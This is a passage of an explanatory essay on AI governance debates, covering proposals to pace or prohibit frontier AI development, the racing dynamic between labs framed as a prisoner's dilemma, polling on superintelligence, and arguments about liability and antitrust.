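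Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues against reacting to events as they come up, partly because events may move too fast, but also because governments can't react well without knowing what they are aiming for. The plan, by the AI Futures Project's forecasters, describes good decisions year by year to 2040 and centres on joint regulation with China. It gives governments a definite goal, but such a detailed plan will probably need frequent changes, and it depends on China agreeing.

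### Slowing down, stopping or carrying on

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement.

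The employees want help because each company fears that slowing down alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 instead of 3.

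But the scores may be wrong if the companies truly fear what they are building. A company that thought racing endangered everyone, including itself, might value winning alone at 2.5 rather than 4. It would then prefer to slow down as long as the other did, and would mainly need proof that the other had. Tools for checking this would be especially useful.

Sam Altman has said that OpenAI may have to pace development so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. In the lead-time example, pacing would lengthen the warning. Mowshowitz argues in his commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the groundwork for pacing has to come first, because without it companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

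The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build one safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. Russell signed the statement and says it isn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. That depends on whether anyone could meet the conditions, because the prohibition would be permanent in practice if scientists never agreed.

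The institute published a poll with the statement. In it, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, since someone can want more regulation and still want their country to win the race.

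The institute had also called for a six-month pause in a 2023 letter, which had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The Sanders–Casar bill would have legal force if Congress passed it. The Los Angeles Times reports that, besides its permanent ban, the bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Supporters of a permanent ban have to believe either that no future discovery could make superintelligence safe enough or that Congress would repeal the law if one did.

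Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) argues that a moratorium would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage. It adds that people once feared electricity too, and reproduces an 1889 cartoon that drew on the death of a lineman in a tangle of wires. But New York City had unsafe overhead wires cut down, and electricity still spread. The example counts against banning a technology, but not against regulating it.

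Sacks opposes new rules, but he doesn't dismiss the worry. In a May 2025 podcast quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called the possibility of a superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate concern, but said people had hyped it far beyond the evidence. When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September 2026, he told them to "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his argument that their two companies are the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. He says they also have commercial reasons to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge lawsuits.

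He has a point about permission, since nothing stops either company from slowing down by itself. But he also says the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is for the companies to agree not to build it. Such an agreement between two dominant competitors could break antitrust law, which he doesn't want to suspend. In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, he warns that China will race ahead if America pauses all development. These two positions are consistent only if the two companies' lead is big enough for them to slow down without losing it.

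Lawsuits also work only for harms that a company can pay for. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more from a $50 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. An irreversible catastrophe might leave nobody to sue, so relying on liability is reasonable only if the worst outcomes are expensive but recoverable, such as a major cyberattack.
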